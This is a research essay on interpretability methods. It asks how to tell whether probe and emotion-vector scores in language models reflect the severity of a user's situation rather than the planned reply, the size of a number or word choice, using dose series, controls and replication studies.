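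The team also looked for a direction that reflects a character's emotion at every token, including tokens where the emotion isn't relevant. They trained a classifier to tell 15 emotions apart in dialogues where characters expressed, hid or had no occasion to show their feelings. It was right in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. They found no convincing evidence of a constant signal and suggest the model may retrieve the information from earlier tokens through attention when needed. If severity works the same way, a low score at the pre-response token doesn't mean that information about the danger is no longer available to the model.

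### A signal that fades before the answer

Fraile Navarro and colleagues report such a case. They gave Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B the same 60 medical vignettes, written as messages from patients, in two versions with identical clinical text. One version let the model answer in its own words. The other added 50 to 60 tokens that asked for one of four lettered options, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. The researchers wanted to know whether the answer format changes how the model represents the clinical case or only how it selects an answer.

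For each version, the researchers trained one of the emergency probes described earlier on the vignette and another on the last token before the answer. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Vignette, lettered | Vignette, free text | Last token, lettered | Last token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

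The drop in probe performance from the vignette to the last token is statistically significant for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B but not for Gemma 3 4B. At the last token in Qwen3-8B, the probe does no better than guessing.

The close match between the two vignette columns is expected, because attention only uses earlier tokens, so answer options that come after the vignette can't affect the activations on it. The fall is more informative. It also appears in the free-text version, so the lettered options can't be its main cause, although they do affect the last token. For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers used a tool that converts an activation into a short verbal description. At the last token of the lettered version, the description was mainly about the answer format, with the medical content secondary, in all 60 cases.

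The Qwen3-8B study and the Tylenol comparison measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the Tylenol comparison, the difference was largest just before the reply.

The most important difference is pooling. For the vignette, Fraile Navarro and colleagues took each feature's highest value anywhere in a text of about 1,000 characters. If one sentence mentions chest pain and another mentions breathlessness, this method picks up both, whether or not the model has combined them. The last token contains only what the model has brought together at that position. The fall from 1.00 to 0.49 is therefore a comparison of a whole text with a single token. The researchers acknowledge a related problem in an appendix and suggest comparing the last content token in each format instead. The high-stakes probes discussed earlier also did worst when they used only the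 last token.

The probes also took a reduced version of the activations as input. Qwen's sparse autoencoder keeps only 100 of its 65,536 features at each token and reconstructs the activation with an error of about 34%, compared with about 14% for the Gemma autoencoders. At a token where formatting dominates, a weak sign of urgency may not be among the 100 features kept. An emotion vector is dense, meaning it uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up small shifts that a sparse autoencoder discards. The probe failed in the model with the least accurate autoencoder, which may be relevant.

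Sample size limits both studies. With 28 emergencies and 32 other cases, the standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC gives a 95% margin of about ±0.15 near 0.5, so the Qwen3-8B results are compatible with a modest signal but not a strong one. A probe trained on 59 cases with 65,536 features may also miss a weak signal that a fixed direction would detect. Anthropic's layer profile covers only one pair of messages, so we can't tell from it how reliably the signal reaches the last token.

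The readings may not come from equivalent positions either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues define their token as the last one in the user's message, but in an appendix they describe it as part of the chat template that follows. They also gave Qwen3-8B plain text without chat formatting, because its autoencoder came from the base model. Their token may therefore function differently from the colon after "Assistant". They read Qwen3-8B only at layer 31 of 36, while Anthropic mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through.

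Both Gemma models kept a clear signal at the last token, so losing it isn't a general property of language models. Qwen3-8B chose an acceptable option in 45 of the 60 lettered cases, so by the final layer, the token that produces the letter must carry some information about urgency. Either the information reached that token after layer 31, the probe missed it, or the researchers measured a different token.

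### Why the last token is hard to read

Recent work on refusals suggests another reason for weak results at this position. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many directions the activations effectively vary along at the token where the chat template hands over to the reply. The measure is the participation ratio. If λ_1, λ_2, … are the variances along the principal components, then

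participation ratio = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

The ratio is 10 when ten components have equal variance and close to 1 when a single component dominates. In four open models, the ratio at the handover token was between 8.6 and 14.7, with the lowest value in Qwen2.5-7B. At tokens with ordinary content, it was above 33 in the three models with reported figures. The handover token seems to have little room for details of the situation that don't affect the start of the reply.

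Such a narrow channel also makes chance results look impressive. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson tested how strongly directions for moral content overlap with a three-dimensional "moral subspace" built from similar directions. He expected a clear overlap, but at the handover token it was only 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions with the same pattern of variance reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile. The test therefore couldn't show whether moral content was present at that position. A test of severity faces the same problem, so its random control directions should match the variance of activations at the token being tested. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space would make the threshold too low.

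### The parallel with harmfulness and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates whether a model registers a request as harmful from whether it is about to refuse. The paper compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's formatting.

Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't separate harmfulness from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore uses the exceptions, which are harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The researchers compared the activations for these exceptions with two clusters, one from refused harmful instructions and one from accepted harmless instructions. The exceptions were closer to the cluster that matched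 their harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but closer to the one that matched the model's behaviour at the last token of the prompt. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, and only the last instruction token showed the harmfulness pattern in every model.

This leaves open whether the model had misjudged the exceptions by the time it reached the last token. To address that, Zhao and colleagues changed the reply that each judgement calls for. After a request such as how to make a cake, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A word that normally signals agreement now meant that the request was harmful. They then steered the model by adding a direction to its activations as it ran. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly",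 while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also report that the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Models refuse less often when researchers delete the formatting tokens after the instruction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found the same drop but attributed it to the unfamiliar input rather than to missing refusal features, so the drop may not show that refusal forms on those tokens. The paper also found that refusal features are most active on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, which is separate evidence that refusal forms there.

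Researchers can also separate a judgement from a decision by comparing their directions at the same token. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction and a moral-judgement direction at the handover token. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3-7B, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B, where the evidence for separation was weakest.

These studies examine the harmfulness of a request, not the severity of what may happen to the user. Their results make it plausible that a user's danger is easiest to detect at the end of the message, and the model's upcoming warning at the pre-response token, but they don't test this.

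### A procedure for telling the two apart

The fact that determines the danger should come early in the user's message, followed by text that is the same in every version. This gives the model later user tokens on which it can combine the fact with its context. The Tylenol message meets this condition because the drug's name and another sentence follow the dose.

The researcher should then choose the tokens before looking at any scores. Three are enough: the last token of the situation's description, the last token of the user's message and the pre-response token. Taking whichever token scores highest is risky because, in Hollowell's replication, at least 52% of the emotion vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Even in documents that contained a vector's emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

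For each pair of messages, each chosen token t and each layer ℓ, the quantity of interest is the difference in scores:

D(ℓ, t) = score of dangerous message − score of safe message

Before the first changed token, D must be zero apart from rounding error, because the model has received identical text up to that point. Any other value means the code has a mistake. After the changed token, a measure of registered danger should give a positive D, averaged over many pairs, on the user's tokens in middle or late layers. Every reading should come from a single token, so that a change in pooling can't cause a fall towards the end. The researcher should choose the layer for the main result using separate data.

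The next step is to hold the situation fixed and change the requested reply. After the description, one version asks for advice and another asks for a French translation of the description. Suppose the scores at the pre-response token are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Reported dose | Advice requested | Translation requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 mg | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 8000 mg | 0.50 | 0.12 |

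The dose raises the score by 0.40 when the user wants advice but by only 0.04 when they want a translation, so most of the effect depends on the kind of reply. If the translation request with 8000 mg scored 0.44 instead, the dose would still raise the score by 0.36, and a planned warning would be an unlikely explanation. The researcher also has to check the replies, because some models will add a warning to the translation.

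A small effect with the translation could also mean that the model assesses danger less thoroughly when the task doesn't call for it. The score at the end of the description helps check this, because the request comes later and can't affect it. If that score already rises with the dose, the model registered the difference before it had any information about the task, and the smaller effect at the pre-response token concerns what reached that position. The check would not work if the request came before the description, because the request could then influence every later token.

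A yes/no question can be reversed in a similar way. "Is this dose dangerous?" and "Is this dose safe?" call for opposite answers to the same message. A score that rises with the dose under both questions isn't tracking the word "yes" or "no". It could still be tracking the verdict the model is about to give, so this check can't replace the translation task.

Finally, researchers can look for exceptions like those Zhao and colleagues used, namely dangerous messages that the model answers without a warning and safe ones that it warns about. The unflagged hazards in the study by Basu and colleagues show that such cases exist. If the score is high for dangerous messages that get no warning and low for safe ones that get one, it tracks the situation rather than the reply. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because a low score for a dangerous message that gets no warning may mean either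 that the score tracks the reply or that the model never registered the danger.

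## Graded prompts, and ruling out the number itself

A pair of messages can show that a score differs between a safe dose and a dangerous one, but not that it follows the amount of danger. Testing that requires graded prompts, which use one template and change a single quantity to make the situation steadily more or less severe. The rest of the message stays the same at every level, so the drug, the user's mood and the request can't produce a trend. Using several levels also shows how the score changes between them. A score that jumps between 500 mg and 1000 mg and then stays level isn't following danger, even though comparing only 500 mg with 8000 mg would suggest that it is.

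A dose series has a built-in weakness because the danger rises with the number. The series removes almost every surface cue except the size of the number, so ruling out the number itself requires other prompts.

### Anthropic's dose series

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote several templates in which a number changes how strongly a person would be expected to react, while the structure and tokens stay nearly constant. They quote one, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X runs from safe to dangerous amounts. They gave the model each version as a user message and measured the emotion vectors at the colon after "Assistant". As the claimed dose approached life-threatening levels, the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell. According to Hong's post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, another template varies how many hours someone has gone without food or drink.

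The researchers conclude that the vectors follow the model's interpretation of the prompt rather than "surface-level lexical or numerical patterns". The dose series is good evidence against a lexical pattern, because the words hardly change, but it doesn't rule out a numerical one. A score that rose by 0.02 each time the number in a message doubled would rise by 0.06 between 1000 mg and 8000 mg of Tylenol, and by the same amount between 1000 and 8000 steps, books or raindrops. The Tylenol series alone couldn't show that such a score depended only on the number.

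The fall in "calm" is partly redundant with the rise in "afraid". Emotion vectors differ mainly in pleasantness, so these two point in partly opposite directions, and one shift in the activations will tend to raise the "afraid" score and lower the "calm" score. Scores at that colon also largely predict the tone of the reply, so a rising series there may reflect a warning that becomes more likely or more forceful with the dose, and controls for the number don't rule that out.

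### Hong's replication on Llama 3.1 8B

Anthropic's model is closed, so outside researchers can't rerun the series on it. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the same 171 emotions and the same number of stories. The dose test used six templates. For each template, Hong read four emotion vectors ("afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm") at the last token in layer 21 of 32, which gives 24 trends. The Tylenol doses ran from 500 to 8000 mg.

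Hong summarised each trend with Spearman's rank correlation between the numbers and the scores, which is 1 if the score rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. The correlation had the expected sign in 19 of the 24 trends, and its absolute value was above 0.7 in 20 of the 24.

Twenty trends are strong, but only 19 run in the right direction, so at least one strong trend runs the wrong way. As many as five could, because five trends have the wrong sign. Between 15 and 19 trends are therefore both strong and in the right direction.

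The 20 strong trends are more impressive if there were more doses, but Hong doesn't state how the doses were spaced. If each dose doubled the last, there were five. Five scores can come in 120 orders, and 16 of those give a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7, so a random order would count as a strong trend 13% of the time. About 3 of the 24 trends would then be strong by chance. If the doses went up in steps of 500 mg, there were sixteen, and a random order would count as strong only about 0.3% of the time.

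The count of 19 correct signs is more informative than the order of the scores. A random order is the wrong comparison, because even a random vector's scores may change steadily with the dose, though they wouldn't reliably change in the predicted direction.

If the 24 signs were independent coin flips, 19 or more would be correct about 0.3% of the time. They aren't independent, because the four vectors share the pleasantness axis, and a single shift along it would determine all four signs for a template. In the extreme case, there are only six independent flips, one per template, and five or more would be correct 11% of the time. The probability of getting a result this good by chance lies somewhere between these two figures, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

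Hong pools all the templates into one count, which also hides the most useful evidence about whether the model is simply responding to large numbers. In some templates a larger number could make the situation better, so "afraid" should fall. Correct signs in those templates would be evidence against a simple response to large numbers, whereas correct signs in the Tylenol and fasting templates would not. A report should give the results for the two kinds of template separately.

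Hong labels the scores as cosine similarities, but they range from about −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine can't be outside −1 to 1. Anthropic's values range from roughly −0.08 to 0.08. Hong attributes the difference to the larger size of Llama's activations, but a cosine divides by that size, so it couldn't explain the difference if the scores were cosines. Hong's scores are probably projections onto vectors of length 1.

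This matters because a projection, unlike a cosine, scales with the activation's length. If the "afraid" score is positive and the "calm" score is negative at a low dose, longer activations at higher doses would raise the "afraid" score and lower the "calm" score, as predicted, even if the activations' direction stayed the same. Recomputing the 24 trends with true cosines would show whether this happened.

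### How models encode numbers

Number size is a serious rival explanation only if the model's activations encode it in a form that a fixed direction can detect. Two lines of research suggest that they do, though in different forms.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that models represent a number digit by digit. The researchers trained circular probes, which map a digit t to a point on a circle:

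(cos(2πt / 10), sin(2πt / 10))

Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on a circle, with 9 next to 0. The researchers also tried other bases and concluded that the models use base 10. One of the models, Mistral 7B, reads each digit as a separate token.

This kind of digit code could account for a difference between 1000 mg and 8000 mg, because the first digit changes, but it does not explain a long, steady rise well. A score measured along any single direction through the circle rises for at most half a turn, or five steps of one digit, before it falls. In a series from 1000 to 9000 mg in steps of 1000, a score that depended only on the first digit would therefore have to switch between rising and falling at least once.

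The size of the number is the more plausible confound. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from a model's activations. The probes for Mistral 7B explained more than 99.8% of the variance on a set of numbers written both as ordinary decimals and in scientific notation, but 51% on numbers in scientific papers. The study suggests that numbers in papers play many roles, and that the model may store their sizes in different parts of its activations.

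A linear code for magnitude produces the kind of trend that a dose series looks for. Let m be the direction along which activations move each time a number doubles, and let d be the emotion vector, scaled to length 1. When the number changes from x₁ to x₂, the projection onto d changes by

(d · m) × log₂(x₂ / x₁)

Going from 1000 to 8000 takes three doublings, so the score changes by 3(d · m). If d and m overlap even slightly, every dose series has a slope. There is no particular reason for an emotion vector to overlap with m, but directions in a model are rarely exactly perpendicular, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

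Both studies examined how a model represents the number itself. How much of the bare magnitude is still present later, at the pre-response token where the severity score is read, is an open question. A researcher can check by training the same kind of magnitude probe at that token.

### Controls that separate danger from size

Each control below changes only the danger, changes only the number, or moves the two in opposite directions.

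| Control | Example | If the score follows danger | If it follows magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless referent | Steps walked instead of milligrams taken | Stays flat | Rises |
| More is safer | Days of heart medicine left for a user cut off by snow | Falls | Rises |
| Other units | 8 g instead of 8000 mg | Stays the same | Drops sharply |
| Danger at both ends | Body temperatures of 33, 37 and 41 °C | High, low, high | Rises throughout |
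| Danger threshold | Doses on both sides of the point where harm begins | Flat, then rises | Rises equally with each doubling |

Quantities for which more is safer give the sharpest contrast, because the two explanations, seriousness and the number itself, predict opposite signs. They also help rule out a vague association between large numbers and drama. However, small values often appear in phrases that sound ominous whatever they refer to, such as "one day left", so the series should run over values such as 3, 10, 30 and 90 and not depend on the lowest one.

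Writing "eight thousand milligrams" instead of "8000 mg" tests whether the model is responding to the digits, but it may not rule out a response to the number's magnitude, since a linear probe can recover magnitude across at least two notations. Changing the unit is more useful, because 8 g and 8000 mg are the same dose but the numbers differ by a factor of 1000, or about ten doublings.

The researcher must compare doses across units, such as 8 g and 1000 mg. A severity score should be higher for 8 g, while a magnitude score should be higher for 1000 mg. Comparing 1 g with 8 g would not separate the two, because the number again doubles three times and a magnitude score would rise just as much as it does in milligrams. The symbols "g" and "mg" may themselves shift the score, so the researcher should measure that shift on something harmless, such as 8 g and 8000 mg of flour.

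Another version gives the dose in tablets, so the total never appears in the text. Two 500 mg caplets make 1000 mg, and sixteen make 8000 mg. If sixteen caplets score about the same as 8000 mg, the score reflects either the product of the two numbers or knowledge that sixteen caplets is far too many. Either would be closer to registering danger than a reaction to one large number.

Quantities that are dangerous at both high and low values need a different summary from the rank correlation Hong used. Suppose a severity score is 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at body temperatures of 33, 35, 37, 39 and 41 °C. The score correctly rises as temperature moves away from 37 °C in either direction, but its rank correlation with temperature is zero. The researcher should instead correlate the score with the distance from 37 °C.

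Most of these controls don't rule out the possibility that a score responds to how surprising a number is in its context, because dangerous values are usually also unusual. People rarely write about taking 8000 mg of Tylenol or having a temperature of 33 °C. A control for this is a prompt with an equally improbable but harmless number, such as a user's claim to have read 8000 pages since breakfast. The score should stay low on such prompts if it tracks danger and rise if it tracks surprise.

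### Placing the bend

A severity score should be flat across doses that are all safe, and start rising where the danger starts. Product labels give a first idea of where that is. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about non-prescription painkillers, lists the limits for adults:

| Product | Largest single dose | Limit in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol Regular Strength | 650 mg | 3250 mg |
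| Tylenol Extra Strength | 1000 mg | 3000 mg |
| Advil (ibuprofen) | 400 mg | 1200 mg |

Doses of 500 and 1000 mg of Tylenol should therefore score alike, even though the second is twice the first. A user who takes 8000 mg has taken more than two and a half days' allowance at once. The template should say that the user took the whole amount at once, because 3000 mg of Extra Strength is the daily limit if spread over the day but three times the largest single dose if taken together.

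A label marks the edge of recommended use, which isn't the point where harm becomes likely. The model may also have its own idea of where that point is, and a score can only bend where the model's information puts the danger. The researcher should therefore ask the model, in a separate conversation for each dose, whether an adult who took this amount at once needs medical help. Call the lowest dose with a "yes" τ. The scores from the original prompts can then be fitted with

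s(x) = a + b log₂ x + c · max(0, log₂(x / τ))

The coefficient b measures the score's steady response to magnitude, and c measures any extra rise above the threshold. If the score tracks only magnitude, b is positive and c is zero.

The rank correlation doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. For example, two invented sets of scores could cover five doses from 500 to 8000 mg, each double the last. The first set is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which rises equally with every doubling. The second is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, which starts to rise only above 1000 mg. The second set follows the pattern of danger more closely, but its rank correlation with the dose is slightly lower, at 0.97 compared with 1.00.

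The largest single dose on Tylenol's label is 1000 mg, which is also the first four-digit number, so a bend in the curve there could come from the extra digit. Doses of 990 and 1010 mg are almost equally safe, so a jump between them would point to the digits. The curve for a second drug with a lower threshold, such as ibuprofen, should bend at a lower dose. If the model treats ibuprofen as dangerous at a different dose from Tylenol and the bend moves accordingly, neither the number of digits nor the size of the number can explain the shift, since both series contain the same numbers.

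The bend at τ could also come from the planned reply, because a model that begins to warn at τ would also begin to prepare a warning there. This test is therefore most informative on the user's own tokens after the dose.

### A worked example with two numbers and two referents

The simplest controlled design crosses two numbers with two things they can refer to. The scores here are invented.

| Message | 1000 | 8000 | Rise |
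|---|---|---|---|
| Milligrams of Tylenol taken | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Steps walked | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The Tylenol score rises by 0.30, but part of that would have happened with any number of that size. The steps put this part at 0.08. What remains is the interaction, the difference between the two rises:

(0.34 − 0.04) − (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22

The highest score, 0.34, can be broken down in the same way. Any message of this form scores 0.02, the mention of a drug adds another 0.02, the large number adds 0.08, and the combination of the large number and the drug adds 0.22. Only the last part can reflect the danger of an overdose, because neither a large number nor a painkiller is dangerous alone. In this example, that part makes up 73% of the rise in the Tylenol series.

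If the score for steps had risen by 0.28 instead, the interaction would be 0.02, and the rise in the dose series would mostly be a response to number size. A negative interaction would mean that the score rises more for the harmless quantity.

The calculation assumes that a large number adds the same amount to the score whatever it refers to, which may be false. If a model stores the sizes of different kinds of quantity in different parts of its activations, as the work on scientific papers suggests it might, a large number of steps may not add the same amount as a large number of milligrams. The interaction would then include some of the number's own effect.

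This risk is smaller if the number refers to something closer to a dose taken. "I just bought 8000 mg of Tylenol for my back pain" keeps the number, the unit, the drug and the pain, and changes only the verb. The purchase is harmless, since 8000 mg is sixteen 500 mg caplets. If the score for buying rises from 0.03 to 0.12, the interaction with taking the drug is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, close to the result from the steps. If it rises from 0.03 to 0.31, the interaction falls to 0.02, and the score tracks large amounts of medicine rather than danger to the user.

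One such table is a single observation, so the researcher should compute the interaction for many templates and check how consistently it is positive. The result can also depend on the measure, because increasing an activation's length increases the size of its projection onto a direction without changing the cosine. If the interaction appears in only one of these measures, the researcher should explain why before attributing it to danger.

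### Three medicines and a step count

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) have now run the harmless-referent control on three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, in *From Stories to Features*. They built 1,036 vectors, each from matched stories about a concept and its opposite, such as honesty and deception. Each vector is the average activation for one side minus the average for the other.

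They took the cheerful Tylenol prompt from Anthropic's comparison of two doses, which differs from the back-pain template, and added three more series:

| Series | Amounts | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | 1000 to 9000 mg | 9 |
| Cough syrup | 100 to 900 ml | 9 |
| Ibuprofen | 100 to 19,200 mg | 14 |
| Steps walked | 1000 to 9000 | 9 |

The steps prompt closely copies the Tylenol prompt and uses the same numbers. The user feels great, has just walked a certain number of steps, has no more pain and wants help doing some more. In the Tylenol, steps and cough syrup series, the largest number is nine times the smallest, so a score that followed the logarithm of the number would rise equally in all three.

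The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the model's activation at the final prompt token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers of each model. They report that similarity to the selected vectors rises with the amount of each drug in all three models, while the response to the step count and the response of a random direction both stay near zero.

The selection weakens this result. For each vector, the team measured the change in cosine from the lowest to the highest amount in every series and computed

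selection score = (Δ Tylenol + Δ ibuprofen + Δ cough syrup) / 3 − Δ steps

They then showed the two vectors with the highest scores for each model. The score is an interaction like the one above, averaged over three drugs. Because they used the same measurements to pick the vectors and to report the result, a gap between the drugs and the steps was bound to appear.

It's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the selection, but probably not all of it does. If the four changes were independent noise of equal size, three-quarters of the winning vectors' score would come from a fall on the steps and only a quarter from a rise on the drugs. Instead, the reported values rise on the drugs and stay flat on the steps. The changes for the three drugs are more likely correlated, which would mean that larger amounts of medicine move the activations in a way that larger step counts don't. This is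 useful evidence against a simple response to magnitude, but it doesn't show that the shared movement represents danger.

The random direction is too easy a comparison. The team selected the concept vectors as the best of 1,036 but drew the random direction without selection. The concept vectors overlap, with four shared directions accounting for half of their variation in Qwen3-8B, so the selection amounted to fewer than 1,036 independent tries, but many more than one. A fair control would draw 1,036 random directions, match their variance to that of the activations at that token, and put them through the same selection.

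A better test needs no new data, because the collection already includes a vector for calm against fear, which could have been chosen in advance from Anthropic's result. Testing the interaction for that vector in each of the three models would be a genuine replication. The team could also select vectors using ibuprofen and the steps, then test them on Tylenol and a new harmless quantity.

The comparison with step counts also doesn't rule out a response to surprising amounts, since walking 9000 steps in a day is ordinary, while 9000 mg of Tylenol is a highly unusual amount to take. Any difference could also reflect the planned reply, which is most visible at the reading position, because a model would normally warn the user who took the Tylenol and encourage the one who walked.

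Even so, this is the strongest published evidence against the number-size explanation. The measurements are true cosines, and those for Llama come from the same layer Hong used, which suggests that activation length alone doesn't explain the trend in Hong's replication.

### Removing number directions from the vector

The other way to control for the number, besides extra prompts, is to find directions that carry quantity and remove them from the severity direction. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used this method on a model's willingness to take risks. They computed directions from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" and added them to the activations of four open models, which became bolder in a card game where turning over more cards brings more reward and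 more risk of a loss.

The instruction mentions risk, but it also asks for a large quantity. To separate the two, the team built control directions from pairs of texts that have nothing to do with risk:

| What the control isolates | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to produce a large quantity | "Always choose a large number" | The same with a small number |
| A statement that many objects exist | 47 books counted on a shelf | 2 books counted on a shelf |
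| The vocabulary of the game, with the count fixed | 12 cards turned over | 12 boxes opened |
| Number tokens with no sentence around them | Numerals such as 32 and 31 | Numerals such as 0 and 1 |

Another control used instructions to always turn over many cards, or always few, with no mention of risk. The resulting direction, added to the model by itself, changed play about one and a half times as much as the risk instruction did. In all four models, it was also more similar to the risk instruction than a second risk instruction was. The bare numerals had almost no similarity to it, and the game's vocabulary had no notable effect on play. The confound was the instruction to produce a large quantity, not the presence of number words.

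When the team removed twelve control directions from the risk instructions' vectors, only 32% of the effect on play remained, with a 95% interval of 18% to 47%. For directions computed from the models' own choices in the game, 74% remained. Most of the loss for the instructions came from removing the quantity controls, so what looked like a direction for risk-taking was largely a direction for big numbers.

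A severity score can be cleaned in the same way as Anthropic's emotion vectors, by projecting out perpendicular directions that span the quantity controls instead of the components from neutral dialogues. The researcher then computes the score's rise across the dose series with the original vector d and again with the cleaned one. Suppose each activation has two numbers, d is (0.6, 0.8), and the only quantity direction is (1, 0). If going from the safe dose to the dangerous one shifts the activation by (2, 1), the original score rises by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The cleaned vector is (0, 0.8), which gives a rise of 0.8, so 40% of the original rise remains. The cleaned vector has to keep its reduced length for this comparison, because stretching it back to length 1 would hide part of the loss.

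The control directions should come from harmless material, such as counts of books. A quantity direction computed from small and large drug doses would also encode danger, so removing it would destroy the signal under test. Removing any set of directions causes some loss, so the researcher should compare that loss with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that their list of controls is necessarily incomplete, and that any shortcut they missed would inflate what remains of the signal. The same is true for severity, so if much of the severity signal remains, that shows only that the tested kinds of quantity aren't the cause.

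Their results also don't show how large the problem is for emotion vectors. A user who reports a dose isn't telling the model to produce a large number, and the bare numerals, the closest match to a changed dose, were the harmless control here. But a reply about an overdose often contains quantities, such as the daily limit, so the controls for readings at the pre-response token should still include instructions to produce large or small numbers.

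### Several templates, and grading without numbers

Adding more doses to one template doesn't make up for having only one template. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a prompt announces an evaluation, keeping the task text fixed and changing only the wording of the announcement. The scores depended more on the wording than on the model. Changing the wording even changed the direction of the trend with model size, and by choosing different prompts he could reproduce two published studies with opposite conclusions. Varying the prompts repaired the measurement, but collecting more test items didn't.

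In Noël's work the prompt determines the probe direction, whereas an emotion vector is fixed before anyone writes a dose prompt. The vector's scores can still depend on the message's wording. The Tylenol series exists in two wordings, one about back pain and one from a user who feels great. Hong ran the first and Scherbakov and colleagues ran the second, both on Llama 3.1 8B but with different vectors. A dose test should use the same vectors on ten or more templates that vary the drug, the opening and the request, and each template should include every dose and every control. Five doses, three referents and ten templates make 150 short prompts, which a small model can process in minutes.

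Researchers can also grade severity without any number. A user can report swallowing one tablet, half the bottle or the whole bottle. These prompts contain no magnitude of the kind the probing studies examine, but their wording changes from level to level and needs its own controls.

Keeman's AIPsy-Affect is a larger resource of this kind for emotions, with moderate texts alongside intense ones. Both sets cover the same emotions in the same areas of life, but the moderate texts lower the stakes through ambiguity, distance in time or milder consequences. An intense text about rage might involve a betrayal that can't be undone, while its moderate counterpart describes irritation that builds over a working day. A clinical psychologist set the levels by judgement, without a numerical scale.

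Keeman predicts from this design that scores should be higher for the intense texts if a model's representation registers how strong an emotion is, and about the same within each emotion if it only sorts texts into categories. He doesn't test either prediction. The same comparison would be useful for severity, because a vector that only detects "a medical problem" could separate the 8000 mg message from a harmless one and still give a strained ankle and a heart attack the same score.

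## Ruling out word matching

People in danger tend to use different words from people who are safe, so a score can separate the two groups by vocabulary alone. A dose series largely avoids this problem because only a number changes, but few dangers come with a convenient number. A test that covers chest pain, house fires and suicidal plans must compare messages with different words, and it needs controls that a mere word matcher would fail. These are the main ones, from weakest to strongest:

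| Control | What a word matcher can still use |
|---|---|
| Remove the words that name the emotion or the danger | Other words that go with serious situations, such as "ambulance" |
| Give each serious text a harmless twin | The words that differ between the twins |
| Use alarming words for harmless situations and plain words for dangerous ones | Phrases and sentence patterns |
| Negate the key fact | The word "not" |
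| Change only an earlier part and keep the ending identical | The changed words, if attention carries them forward |

### Keyword-free texts and their neutral twins

AIPsy-Affect, which Keeman released in April 2026, combines the first two controls. It contains 480 short third-person texts. Of these, 192 depict a situation that evokes one of eight emotions, such as rage or terror, without using any word for it. They cover six kinds of situation, from financial betrayal to medical failure, with four texts per emotion for each kind. Another 192 are matched neutral versions. The remaining 96 are split equally between moderate-intensity texts and vivid texts with no emotional content, such as a description of a lathe cutting brass. The vivid texts help show whether a probe responds to rich detail rather than emotion.

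The texts may not contain the emotion's name, close synonyms, related forms or phrases such as "lost his temper". Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the texts, checked them against lists of emotion words and rewrote any that contained a listed word.

In one pair, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version, the balance is zero and his brother has signed six withdrawals over nine months, each just too small to trigger a report. The latest was in the same week that the brother sat at the father's table and urged him to save more for her. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%, the six transactions are automatic deposits, and the father adds the figures to a spreadsheet. The texts are 82 and 81 words long, and neither mentions a feeling.

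Keeman concludes that a representation that distinguishes the two sets can't depend on emotion keywords. That is correct, but the sets still differ in other words. In this pair, "thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" appear only in the emotional text, and "grown", "automatic" and "spreadsheet" only in the neutral one.

His own checks show that such differences matter. He ran three text-analysis tools on the collection. VADER scores sentiment mainly by adding up values from a word list. The NRC Emotion Lexicon links words to emotions and to positive or negative sentiment. The third tool is a small transformer trained to classify emotions, which takes context into account. Keeman reports a rank statistic, U, for each comparison. Dividing it by the 192 × 192 possible pairings of an emotional text with a neutral one gives an AUROC:

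| Tool | Score compared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | Overall sentiment, with negative counted as emotional | 0.69 |
| NRC lexicon | Share of negative words (1.3% against 0.9%) | 0.61 |
| Emotion classifier | Probability that the text is emotional (0.44 against 0.24) | 0.73 |

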